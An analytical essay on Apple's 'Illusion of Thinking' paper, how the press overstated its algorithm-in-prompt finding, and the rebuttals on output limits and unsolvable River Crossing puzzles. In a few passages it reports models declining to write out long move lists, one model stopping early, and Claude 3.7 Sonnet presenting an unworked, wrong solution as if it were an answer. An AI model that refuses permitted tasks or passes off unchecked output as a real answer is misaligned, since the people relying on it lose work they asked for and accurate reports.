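# Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" and the claim that AI models fail even when given the solution algorithm

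## The Apple paper and how its claim was reported

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI models cope with logic puzzles of growing size. Within days, newspapers, trade sites and a widely read newsletter had reported, roughly, that the best "reasoning" models fail at a children's puzzle even when given the instructions. The paper's finding was narrower. On long versions of the puzzle, called the Tower of Hanoi, the models stopped producing correct answers at about the same puzzle size whether or not the prompt contained a procedure for solving it. Much of the later dispute is about the difference between this finding and the way it was reported.

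### Reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Shojaee and colleagues call these systems "large reasoning models", or LRMs. The working often includes false starts and checks. Every model has an output limit, the largest number of tokens it may write in one response, and both the working and the answer count towards it.

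The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.

The standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is recursive, meaning it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it. To move N disks from the first peg to the third, you move the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third, then move the N − 1 disks onto it. Each move of N − 1 disks breaks down in the same way until only single disks remain. With three disks, the solution takes seven moves: small disk to the third peg, medium disk to the second, small disk onto the medium one, large disk to the third peg, small disk to the first, medium disk onto the large one,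 and small disk onto the medium one.

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1 moves, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(N) = 2^N − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move to the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. Eight disks therefore need at least 255 moves and ten need 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rule for producing it stays the same. At about ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 tokens, not counting any working the model writes.

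### The study

Shojaee and colleagues wanted a test whose difficulty they could increase gradually. The usual mathematics benchmarks do not allow this, and their questions may have been in the models' training data. The researchers noted that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 one, while models scored lower, which suggests that some of the 2024 questions were in the training data.

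So the researchers used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks makes each puzzle larger without changing its rules.

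Most of the experiments compared matched pairs of models. One pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. The other was the reasoning model R1 and its ordinary counterpart V3, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers preferred these models because their reasoning is visible. They added OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning is hidden, where final accuracy was enough. They collected 25 responses per model for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per response.

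For the Tower of Hanoi, models had to list every move. A program then replayed the list on a simulated board, checking that each move took the named disk from the top of its peg and did not place it on a smaller one. A solution could pass even if it used more moves than necessary. One illegal move failed the whole answer, so a model that made 200 legal moves before its first error scored the same as one whose second move was illegal.

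The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, sometimes better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to about zero, which "The Illusion of Thinking" calls "complete accuracy collapse". The size at which accuracy collapsed varied with the model and the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never.

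The team was also puzzled that the models' reasoning, which grew longer as the puzzles grew, began to shrink near the point of collapse, although the models had tokens to spare. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Another surprise was that the number of moves a puzzle needed did not predict failure from one type of puzzle to the next. Claude often got about 100 moves into the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but it went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues thought it likely that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models had rarely seen them in training.

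### Publication and revision

The first version appeared as a preprint on 7 June 2025 and was the only one available to the press that month. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning, later accepted the paper for the main track of its 2025 meeting. The main track accepted 24.52% of 21,575 submissions that year, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The authors also posted a revised preprint with an appendix that answers critics, changes some of the puzzle sizes and adds experiments.

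Shojaee and colleagues softened the abstract slightly for the conference version. The June abstract ended with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and they cut "crucial" and "true". They also changed a collapse "to zero" to one "to near-zero", and "surprising limitations" in exact computation to "surprising behaviors". They kept the statement, about the algorithm test, that the models "fail to use explicit algorithms". Apple's research site still carries the June abstract.

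### From the paper to the headlines

That sentence in the abstract is stronger than the result behind it. The researchers added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt and found that accuracy did not improve. In the introduction they call this a "failure to benefit from explicit algorithms", which is fair. But the result doesn't establish that models "fail to use" the algorithm, because a model that already knew the procedure would gain nothing from being given it again, however well it carried out the steps.

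The body of the paper is more careful in places. The result appears under the heading "Open Questions", and its discussion ends with a call for further research into how models manipulate symbols. In a paragraph on limitations, the paper acknowledges that the puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". But the conclusion refers to "fundamental limitations in current models" and suggests that present approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", a hedge that headlines were unlikely to keep.

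The finding reached its largest early audience through Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus quoted a private message from Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the paper. Mirzadeh drew attention to the experiment in which the model is given the algorithm and "all it has to do is follow the steps", and added that "this is not helping their performance at all". He said the team was not arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits and humans have none. Yet he drew a sweeping conclusion from the models' written working: "their process is not logical and intelligent". The paper contains no sentence that blunt, so if this is an overstatement, it came from one of the paper's authors and not from the press.

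Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" and thought it an embarrassment that language models could not reliably solve a puzzle whose source code is all over the web. In the same post, he acknowledged what he called a weakness in the argument, which is that "many (not all) humans screw up" the puzzle at eight disks too. He answered that people built computers precisely to do long, tedious calculations without error, and that a machine with general intelligence ought to combine human adaptiveness with that reliability. That is a reasonable thing to want from a machine, but people can reason without such reliability, so his answer changes the criticism from an inability to reason to a lack of reliability over hundreds of steps.

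Marcus's concession got less attention than the headline claim. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he wrote that well over 150,000 people had read his first post, a record for his newsletter. The Guardian ran an adaptation under a headline about "billion-dollar AIs" that "break down over puzzles a child can do", and the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, republished Marcus's post, including the concession, on its blog. The Guardian's comparison with a child obscures the size of the task. Marcus had written that a bright and patient seven-year-old can manage the Tower of Hanoi with practice, and had advised beginners to start with a few disks. The models could also solve the puzzle with a few disks, but failed when they had to write out 255 or more moves without a mistake.

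Several reports went further than either Marcus or the paper. In *Frontier AI Models Are Getting Stumped by a Simple Children’s Game*, Tangermann wrote for the site Futurism that "even the simplest of puzzles" had defeated OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini. The Apple team tested o3-mini, a smaller model than o3, and reported no results for Gemini, which it mentioned only as an example of this type of model. Tangermann also shortened Mirzadeh's message. He replaced Mirzadeh's statement that the algorithm did not help with the words "the model still failed", which turned a lack of improvement into a failure, and he did not mention the puzzle size at which it occurred. He also left out the disclaimer about human limits, so the remark about an illogical process directly follows the algorithm test.

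The Wall Street Journal shortened the claim further. In a 14 June column, reposted on Bownds's blog (Bownds, 2025, *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’*), the technology columnist Christopher Mims wrote that a precocious child could solve these puzzles with a little instruction, and that when AIs get the same kind of instruction "they can't follow it". Taken literally, this is false, because the same models followed the rules of the game through dozens of moves and solved the smaller puzzles. Mims left some room for doubt by quoting Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who thought developers might well overcome such limits soon.

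In the trade press, ITPro's *‘A complete accuracy collapse’* reported that accuracy fell to zero even with the algorithm in the prompt, "implying the limitation is inherent to reasoning models". The paper's conclusion uses the word "inherent" about a different result from the algorithm test. The models' working got shorter near the point of collapse, which Shojaee and colleagues took to suggest "an inherent compute scaling limit in LRMs". Their introduction also asked whether models reason in a general way or rely on forms of pattern matching. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) gave reliance on pattern matching as the paper's "take-home".

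Some of the coverage did not overstate the paper's findings. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) asked whether the models can reason, answered "Sure, up to a point", and reported that the paper had already drawn rebuttals. The best known of these, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' collapse in accuracy to output limits and unfair scoring. ACS's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*, a report for Australian computing professionals, accurately quoted the researchers' phrases "complete accuracy collapse" and "fundamental limitations", so if those phrases claim too much, Apple is responsible. The programmer Simon Willison, who said he had only skimmed the paper, thought it had received "way more attention than it warranted". He attributed this largely to the title, which appealed to readers who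 already believed that language models are overhyped.

Later retellings overstated what the models had been given. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, the blogger Philipp Dubach described providing the explicit algorithm as "essentially giving the models the answers". He also relayed an objection from another blogger, Sean Goedecke, that such puzzles require rote execution of an algorithm more than the kind of reasoning used in mathematics problems. Shin (2025), in a November write-up for a machine learning reading group in Austin, also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, described models "failing even when given exact solutions". The exact solution to an eight-disk puzzle is a list of 255 moves, which a model would only need to copy. The Apple team instead supplied about twenty lines of pseudocode, from which the model still had to work out every move and keep track of every disk.

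By the following summer, at least one prominent account omitted the algorithm. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described a credible critique in which reasoning models collapsed "under surprisingly simple conditions", and mentioned it alongside the gold medals that such models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

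## The test in which models were given the algorithm

The claim that reasoning models cannot follow instructions is based on one experiment, which takes up a paragraph, a chart and part of an appendix in the Apple paper. In the June version, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program) only for the Tower of Hanoi. In the revised version, they added Checker Jumping in response to critics.

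### The Tower of Hanoi prompt

The pseudocode defines a function, Solve, whose main inputs are the number of disks to move, the peg they start on, the peg they should end on and the spare peg. The pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2. If there is only one disk, Solve moves it and stops. Otherwise it follows the usual recursive solution, calling itself once before it moves the largest disk and once after.

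For three disks, the starting call is Solve(3, 0, 2, 1), which means "move three disks from peg 0 to peg 2, using peg 1 as the spare". That call stays open until the puzzle is finished. The table shows which other calls are open at each move. Disk 1 is the smallest.

| Move | Calls open inside Solve(3, 0, 2, 1) | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve(2, 0, 1, 2), then Solve(1, 0, 2, 1) | disk 1, peg 0 to peg 2 |
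| 2 | Solve(2, 0, 1, 2) | disk 2, peg 0 to peg 1 |
| 3 | Solve(2, 0, 1, 2), then Solve(1, 2, 1, 0) | disk 1, peg 2 to peg 1 |
| 4 | none | disk 3, peg 0 to peg 2 |
| 5 | Solve(2, 1, 2, 0), then Solve(1, 1, 0, 2) | disk 1, peg 1 to peg 0 |
| 6 | Solve(2, 1, 2, 0) | disk 2, peg 1 to peg 2 |
| 7 | Solve(2, 1, 2, 0), then Solve(1, 0, 2, 1) | disk 1, peg 0 to peg 2 |

The pegs change roles from one call to the next. Peg 1 is the spare in the starting call, the target in the call inside it, and the spare again one level further in. Someone running the procedure by hand has to remember each peg's role in every open call and whether that call has made its own move yet. Each call makes exactly one move, so eight disks take 255 calls, with up to eight open at once. A computer stores these records automatically, but a language model has to write them into its working or reconstruct them from what it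 has already written.

The solver also has to keep track of the board, because the pseudocode does not name the disk to move. It refers to whichever disk is on top of the starting peg, and a note in the prompt reminds the model to track this. (A call for n disks always moves disk n, which would save the lookup, but the prompt leaves the model to notice that.)

One simpler rule is to write the move number in binary and move the disk whose number matches the position of the last 1, counting from the right. For the seven moves above, this gives disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. A solver using this rule has no nested calls to remember, and later experimenters gave models rules of this kind.

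The Apple prompt ended by telling the model that it "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", so a model could ignore the pseudocode, solve the puzzle in its own way and still obey the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues reported how accurate the answers were, but not how often the models worked through the algorithm's calls. Mirzadeh told Marcus that all the model has to do is follow the steps, which is a stricter instruction than the one the models received.

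### The result

The researchers ran the test on DeepSeek's R1 and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. Their evidence that accuracy did not improve is a chart. The text gives no percentages for the runs with the algorithm, no error margins and no list of puzzle sizes, although the researchers dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks from the revised version. Without the algorithm, R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, according to the revised appendix, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

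The blogger Goedecke (2025) read the result slightly differently in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, writing that the algorithm "sort of works", in that a model could manage one more disk, but that the effect was not substantial. One more disk doubles the number of moves, so that gain, if real, would matter more than he allowed.

The experiment was too small to settle whether giving models the algorithm improved their accuracy. With 25 responses at each puzzle size, a model whose true success rate is 50% will often score anywhere between 30% and 70%, so a moderate gain could easily go unnoticed. The collapse in accuracy is much more certain, because if all 25 responses fail, the true success rate is very probably below about 11%.

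### Why the algorithm might not have helped

Shojaee and colleagues expected the algorithm to help because they thought devising a solution, which involves searching for moves and checking them, should take much more computation than executing one. When accuracy did not rise, they concluded that the models were weak at carrying out and verifying steps as well as at finding a strategy.

That conclusion follows only if the models lacked the method before they received it. Suppose a model starts from a correct method in a share k of its responses and carries it out without error in a share e of those. Its accuracy is then k × e. Supplying the algorithm can raise k to 1 but does not change e, unless the pseudocode also makes the steps easier to carry out. If the model already knew the method, k was already close to 1, and accuracy should stay the same whatever the reason for the errors.

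The same formula shows which puzzle sizes are informative. At ten disks e is close to zero, so accuracy will be close to zero for any value of k, and we can't tell from a failure whether the model knew the method. The useful sizes are those at which the models sometimes succeeded, roughly six to eight disks. If half of the seven-disk responses had lacked the method, supplying it should have about doubled the accuracy. If accuracy was fairly high to begin with, even 25 responses would probably have been enough to detect a change that large.

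The models did no better when given the algorithm, which is reasonable evidence that they weren't failing because they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. It doesn't show why they failed to carry out the solution. The result would be the same if they made occasional slips, lost their place among the nested calls, ran out of tokens or decided not to write out hundreds of moves.

There is good independent evidence that the models had already learned the method. Goedecke pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm appears "over and over" in training data. He also tried some of Apple's prompts on R1. Given ten disks, R1 began its reasoning by stating the recursive solution and the formula for the number of moves. It correctly calculated that 1,023 moves were needed, then described writing them all out by hand as impossible. This is one response from one model, but R1 was one of the two models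 in Apple's test.

The other model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stated the algorithm unprompted when someone reran the ordinary test. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), the June rebuttal about output limits, also reported that Claude and other models could write a correct recursive program for 15 disks. Apple's own results also suggest that Claude already knew the algorithm, since it succeeded with five disks, which take the same procedure as eight.

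In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who are affiliated with Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, attributed the failures to execution rather than planning, because the models gained little from a supplied strategy but could write a program that solves the puzzle. They cited the Apple experiment in support. Their interpretation is close to what Shojaee and colleagues had concluded, and very different from the claim that the models cannot reason.

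The critics' point does not excuse the failure, because a model that knows a procedure, has it in front of it and still cannot produce 255 correct moves has failed to execute it. But their point does undercut the idea that supplying the algorithm made the test more damning. If the models already knew the method, the ordinary Tower of Hanoi test was also a test of execution, and adding the pseudocode more or less repeated that test.

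Researchers who accept that the problem is execution can still disagree about whether to call it a failure of reasoning. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which the prompt contained the binary rule. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the paper attributes the collapse to small random errors adding up.

### The Checker Jumping test

In the revised appendix, Shojaee and colleagues addressed the objection that models had memorised the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. They repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a puzzle whose solution they thought the models knew less well. They argued that if familiarity explained the first result, providing the algorithm should clearly help on this puzzle. It did not, and they reported "very similar patterns for both puzzles", again showing the results in a chart without giving percentages in the text.

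The puzzle was in principle a good choice for this test. The board is a row of 2N + 1 cells, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and one empty cell between them. Red checkers move only to the right and blue ones only to the left. A checker can slide into the empty cell next to it or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. Swapping the two sides takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, so four checkers a side need only 24, and the researchers reported a collapse at about that size. The length of the move list is therefore a less likely explanation than in the Tower of Hanoi, and not knowing the method is a more likely one, so a clear set of steps ought to have helped.

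The pseudocode in the Checker Jumping prompt describes a search rather than the steps of a solution. For each checker along the board, it tries a move of one cell and then a move of two. The prompt also includes a note to check each move against the rules and to use backtracking, which means undoing moves that don't lead to a solution and trying others. It doesn't indicate which of the legal moves is the right one.

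A board with two checkers a side, `RR_BB`, shows what this involves:

- The first legal move slides a red checker into the gap and gives `R_RBB`, which is correct.
- The next legal move in the pseudocode's order slides the other red checker up behind it. This gives `_RRBB`, where no checker can move, so the solver has to take the move back.
- The solver then jumps a blue checker over a red one, which gives `RBR_B` and is correct.
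- The next move to try slides a red checker into the gap and gives `RB_RB`. That position is also lost, but the solver has to try four more moves to find this out.

After that, the search goes straight to the solution. In all, it makes 14 legal moves and takes back six of them, leaving a solution of eight moves. This board is far smaller than the ones on which the models failed.

The prompt made the search harder in other ways. The pseudocode uses a helper function, TryMove, without defining it, and the printed version has no line that adds a move to the list. The puzzle's general instructions also required the model to write out, in its working, the complete list of moves for each potential solution it explored, which makes a search with many dead ends very long.

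A prompt that did prescribe the steps was possible. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes Checker Jumping as a puzzle that needs search, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, but Pushkin and Abbé gave their models a rule that avoids it. The solver looks at the gap, lists the legal moves (there are never more than four) and rejects any that would create one of three losing patterns:

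- the gap with two red checkers immediately to its right, unless both are already in their final places;
- the mirror image, with two blue checkers immediately to its left;
- the gap with a blue checker on its left and a red one on its right, neither of them in its final place.

Any remaining move is safe. On the small board above, the rule rejects both `_RRBB` and `RB_RB` at once, so the solver never has to backtrack.

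This objection to the Checker Jumping test comes from reading the published prompt, and no experiment in the Apple paper compares the search with a rule of this kind. A backtracking search is still an algorithm, as Shojaee and colleagues could reply, and a solver who carried it out perfectly, with enough room to write, would reach the answer. But they had expected the algorithm to help because executing a solution takes less work than finding one, and a model that runs this pseudocode still has to find the solution. The lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence of whether models can follow prescribed steps, and it does not resolve the objection about familiarity.

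River Crossing might have made a better second test. A correct procedure could have helped models more there, since they had probably seen the puzzle less often in training than the Tower of Hanoi, but Shojaee and colleagues reported no test in which models were given an algorithm for it. Goedecke conceded that the best reply to his post was that he had focused on the Tower of Hanoi and neglected the puzzles on which models failed much sooner.

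## The rebuttal about output limits and Apple's reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment by Opus and Lawsen, is dated 10 June 2025, three days after the Apple preprint. (Some listings give its title as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*.) Its main objection was that the models lacked room to write out their answers, and pseudocode is little use to a model without that room. It also argued that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

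### A joke that readers took seriously

Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI policy at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the comment with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The model is listed as first author, as "C. Opus" of Anthropic, which led some people to attribute the comment to the company. The trade site RCR Wireless did so in *Anthropic fires back* and later added a correction. Shin presented the comment to the Austin reading group in November as the work of Anthropic researchers, and corrected the write-up after hearing from a colleague at Anthropic.

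By then Lawsen had explained himself in a blog post called *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*. He had meant the comment as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*), but then a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," Lawsen wrote. The AI news site The Decoder reported that he called the comment a joke filled with errors and found its spread "kind of scary".

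Some of the errors are easy to spot. For example, the comment cites the Apple paper with the arXiv number of DeepSeek's R1 paper. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and thought it pathetic that people were still sharing it as a serious reply. Kellogg nevertheless thought it had found real problems. Whether an answer fits into 64,000 tokens doesn't depend on whether Lawsen was joking, and serious critics made several of the same points, so each objection needs to be checked separately.

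### Whether the answers fit

Each move takes about ten tokens, so the number of disks determines the length of an answer. The last column of this table shows the number of tokens left from a 64,000-token limit after the answer, divided by the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Share of the limit | Tokens left for working, per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 241 |
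| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 53 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 6 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | none |

The output limit makes puzzles with 13 or more disks impossible to solve. Apple's June tests went up to 20 disks, where the answer alone would take more than ten million tokens. Every model was certain to score zero on puzzles over the limit, so those scores don't measure reasoning. But the limit can't explain why Claude's accuracy collapsed at eight disks, because Claude had room to write the complete list of moves 25 times.

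The sizes in between are harder to judge. A careful solver might note the position of every disk after each move, which takes perhaps 25 tokens with ten disks. An allowance of 53 tokens a move leaves room for that but little else. At 12 disks, a model would have to write the answer with almost no working. The limit could therefore have lowered scores from about ten disks upwards, but accuracy had already collapsed at smaller sizes.

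The first version of the comment reached a very different result because Opus and Lawsen assumed that a model had to write out the full sequence of moves again at every step, at about five tokens a move. On that assumption, a puzzle with M moves takes about 5M² tokens, or roughly 20,000 for six disks, 81,000 for seven and 325,000 for eight. The largest puzzle that fits is then six disks for Claude and R1, and seven for o3-mini, which had a limit of 100,000 tokens. (The first version gave "7 – 8" and 8, slightly more than its own formula allows.) An output limit near the size where accuracy collapsed would have fully explained the collapse.

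But the assumption was wrong, because Apple's prompt asked for the complete list once for each solution the model explored in its working and once more in the final answer, not after every move. R1 also solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts, which would be impossible under the formula. In the second version, Lawsen switched to ten tokens a move, which puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 disks.

Shojaee and colleagues made much the same calculation in their revised appendix. They replied that reasoning models begin to collapse at seven and eight disks, or about 100 to 200 moves, "well within the context limits". They removed the puzzles above 12 disks to address the concern about larger sizes. They also added "mostly" to the main text's claim that models near the point of collapse operate well below their limits. Their reply is convincing on the eight-disk result, which matters most for the claim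 about following steps.

### Whether the models chose to stop

Once the output limit was revised to 12 or 13 disks, it could no longer explain the collapse at eight. Opus and Lawsen instead claimed that models see how long the answer will be and choose to cut it short. Their evidence came from an X user, @scaling01, who had rerun the Tower of Hanoi test with Apple's prompts. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Opus and Lawsen took this to mean that the model understood the solution and had decided against writing it all out. They didn't report how often models did this, or at what puzzle sizes.

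Goedecke made a related objection after seeing R1 write that listing 1,023 moves by hand was impossible. Past eight or nine disks, he argued, the model stops working through the moves and looks for a shortcut, so the test no longer measures the same skill. This would also explain why the models' reasoning got shorter on the largest puzzles. Even with fewer disks, R1 wrote that the job would be tedious before starting on it. Goedecke said nobody knew whether the model could complete the thousand moves if it persisted, and he expected the right prompt or some extra training could make it persist. He had seen only R1's reasoning, and said he would concede the point if other models behaved differently.

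Claude seems to have behaved similarly. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi test for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (Chan, 2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand and stated the correct algorithm. It then gave a wrong solution in the requested format, without having worked through it. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list of moves. Chan saw good judgement in this behaviour. That is a fair description of the refusals, but giving a wrong answer after noting that the task is too long doesn't show much judgement.

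Apple's best evidence against early stopping is the position of the first wrong move. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the appendix gives both figures). With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves. Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it had got past move 100 with ten. A model that runs out of tokens or stops early leaves an incomplete list of correct moves, but these lists apparently contained early mistakes.

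The word "apparently" is needed because the accuracy scores didn't separate the two kinds of failure. A list of 60 correct moves that stops short of the goal scores zero, just like a list with an illegal move. The researchers recorded the type of each failure, but the paper doesn't give a count by type or explain what position they recorded for a list that ended early. If they used the last move, early stops would look like early errors in the charts. Their software also deleted comments (any text after a # sign) before grading, so it could have removed a note that the pattern continues.

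The researchers also filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format, which may have removed outright refusals. They don't report how many responses they removed. R1's score of 18.2% must be based on a number of responses other than 25, because with 25 every score would be a multiple of 4%.

Early stopping still looks unlikely to explain most of the failures, since Chan also described wrong solutions rather than lists that broke off. Skipping the working is a more plausible cause, at least on the larger puzzles, because a model that writes hundreds of moves without tracking the puzzle's state will probably make an early mistake. It is uncertain whether this happened at eight disks. Chan saw Claude skip the working from nine disks upwards, while @scaling01 put the change at about seven. If Chan is right, Claude was still working through the eight-disk puzzle when it failed.

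### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

The comment's strongest objection was about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of actors and agents and a boat that holds three. The June paper included puzzles of that size and gave the boat's capacity as three for all the larger puzzles. Opus and Lawsen complained that models were getting zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", although they quoted no response in which a model had done so.

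It is not certain what size of boat Apple used. A reader of Chan's post pointed out that the June appendix mentioned a three-person boat only for puzzles of up to five pairs, which might mean that the larger puzzles had a bigger boat. Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading of the appendix, but noted that the main text still described a three-person boat. He suggested that the person who specified the puzzle may have known about the problem while the person who ran the experiments did not.

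In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues wrote that puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat for four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", and they limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They didn't say whether the June models had faced impossible puzzles. Their main defence was that accuracy mostly collapses from three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings. The computational linguist Sukhareva, in *On Illusion of Thinking*, called the impossible puzzles the Apple paper's biggest weakness but made the same point about three pairs. The defence holds because the early collapse remains when the impossible puzzles are removed, and an 11-move answer is far too short to reach an output limit.

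Opus and Lawsen had a separate explanation for that early collapse. They argued that move counts are a poor way to compare the puzzles, because each Tower of Hanoi move follows from a fixed rule, while River Crossing requires a search through possible crossings. Chan agreed, though he thought the comment had probably overstated the formal difficulty of both River Crossing and Blocks World. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the search for 11 crossings is vastly smaller than the search for 255 Tower of Hanoi moves. They were right that the three-pair puzzle is small, because six people and a boat can be on two banks in at most 128 ways, and the rules forbid many of those. But a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi rule doesn't have to search.

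Chan's own trials produced better evidence for Apple's side, which he offered as the best case for the Apple paper. Models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he used its familiar names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", instead of actors and agents. Sometimes a model gave the right final answer without having reached it in its working, which suggested that it had memorized the solution. This evidence also counts against the Apple researchers' guess that examples are scarce on the web, since Wikipedia has a solution for three pairs.

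### Asking for a program instead

For their own test, Opus and Lawsen asked models to write a function in Lua, a small programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. They reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and described these as the same models Apple had tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in Apple's study. They gave no percentages or number of trials, and acknowledged in a footnote that they had run too few trials for a reliable statistical result.

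Even a perfect score would have shown only that the models knew the algorithm, because the computer running the program carries out the steps that the models got wrong in Apple's test. Opus and Lawsen concluded that the models' reasoning was intact and that Apple had confused "reasoning" with "typing". But to produce 255 correct moves, a model also has to keep track of the disks, because each move depends on where the earlier ones left them.

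The critics' better argument for allowing programs was that people would use them too. Chan admitted that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error and would write a script instead. He thought that recognizing when a problem calls for a program, and writing it, was closer to the kind of intelligence that matters. He also asked why anyone should judge a language model without tools when ordinary chatbots can already run code.

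Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to assess the models' reasoning and did not need the solutions. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand, even though software could do it instantly. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model that writes a correct program might only be recalling it. They were right to exclude tools for the narrow question of whether a model can carry out steps it has been given, because a tool would carry out the steps for it.

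Their broader arguments are weaker. They argued that a model could use tools well without understanding the problem, and cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. But a model that followed their pseudocode perfectly would also be following a rulebook, so by this argument success on their own test wouldn't show understanding either. They also asked how a model that can't reliably perform sequential steps could be expected to write complex code. In the Lua test, though it was small, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a working program for a puzzle whose moves it could not list.

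## Later experiments that gave models the steps

### Small slips over many moves

A model able to follow a procedure can still fail a long puzzle by making occasional mistakes. If it gets each move right with probability p, regardless of what came before, the chance of listing M moves without a mistake is p^M, which falls quickly as M grows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
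|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will usually solve the puzzle with five disks and almost always fail with nine, although its error rate per move is the same. A small, steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. Cutting that rate to a tenth delays the collapse by only about three disks.

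Apple's figures for R1 roughly fit this pattern. R1's score of 18.2% with eight disks corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it should solve the nine-disk puzzle about 3% of the time, which fits its collapse at that size. Claude's results fit less well. With a constant error rate, the first wrong move should come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks, but Claude sometimes made its first wrong move earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

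In their revised appendix, Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so over thousands of tokens it will sometimes pick an unlikely, wrong one. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token. R1 still collapsed at eight disks with this setting, one disk sooner than with ordinary sampling, and the researchers concluded that sampling was not the main cause.

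The result shows that R1's most probable token was sometimes wrong, so unlucky picks can't be the whole explanation. But compounding errors are still a possible explanation, because a small chance that the most probable token is wrong also adds up over many moves.

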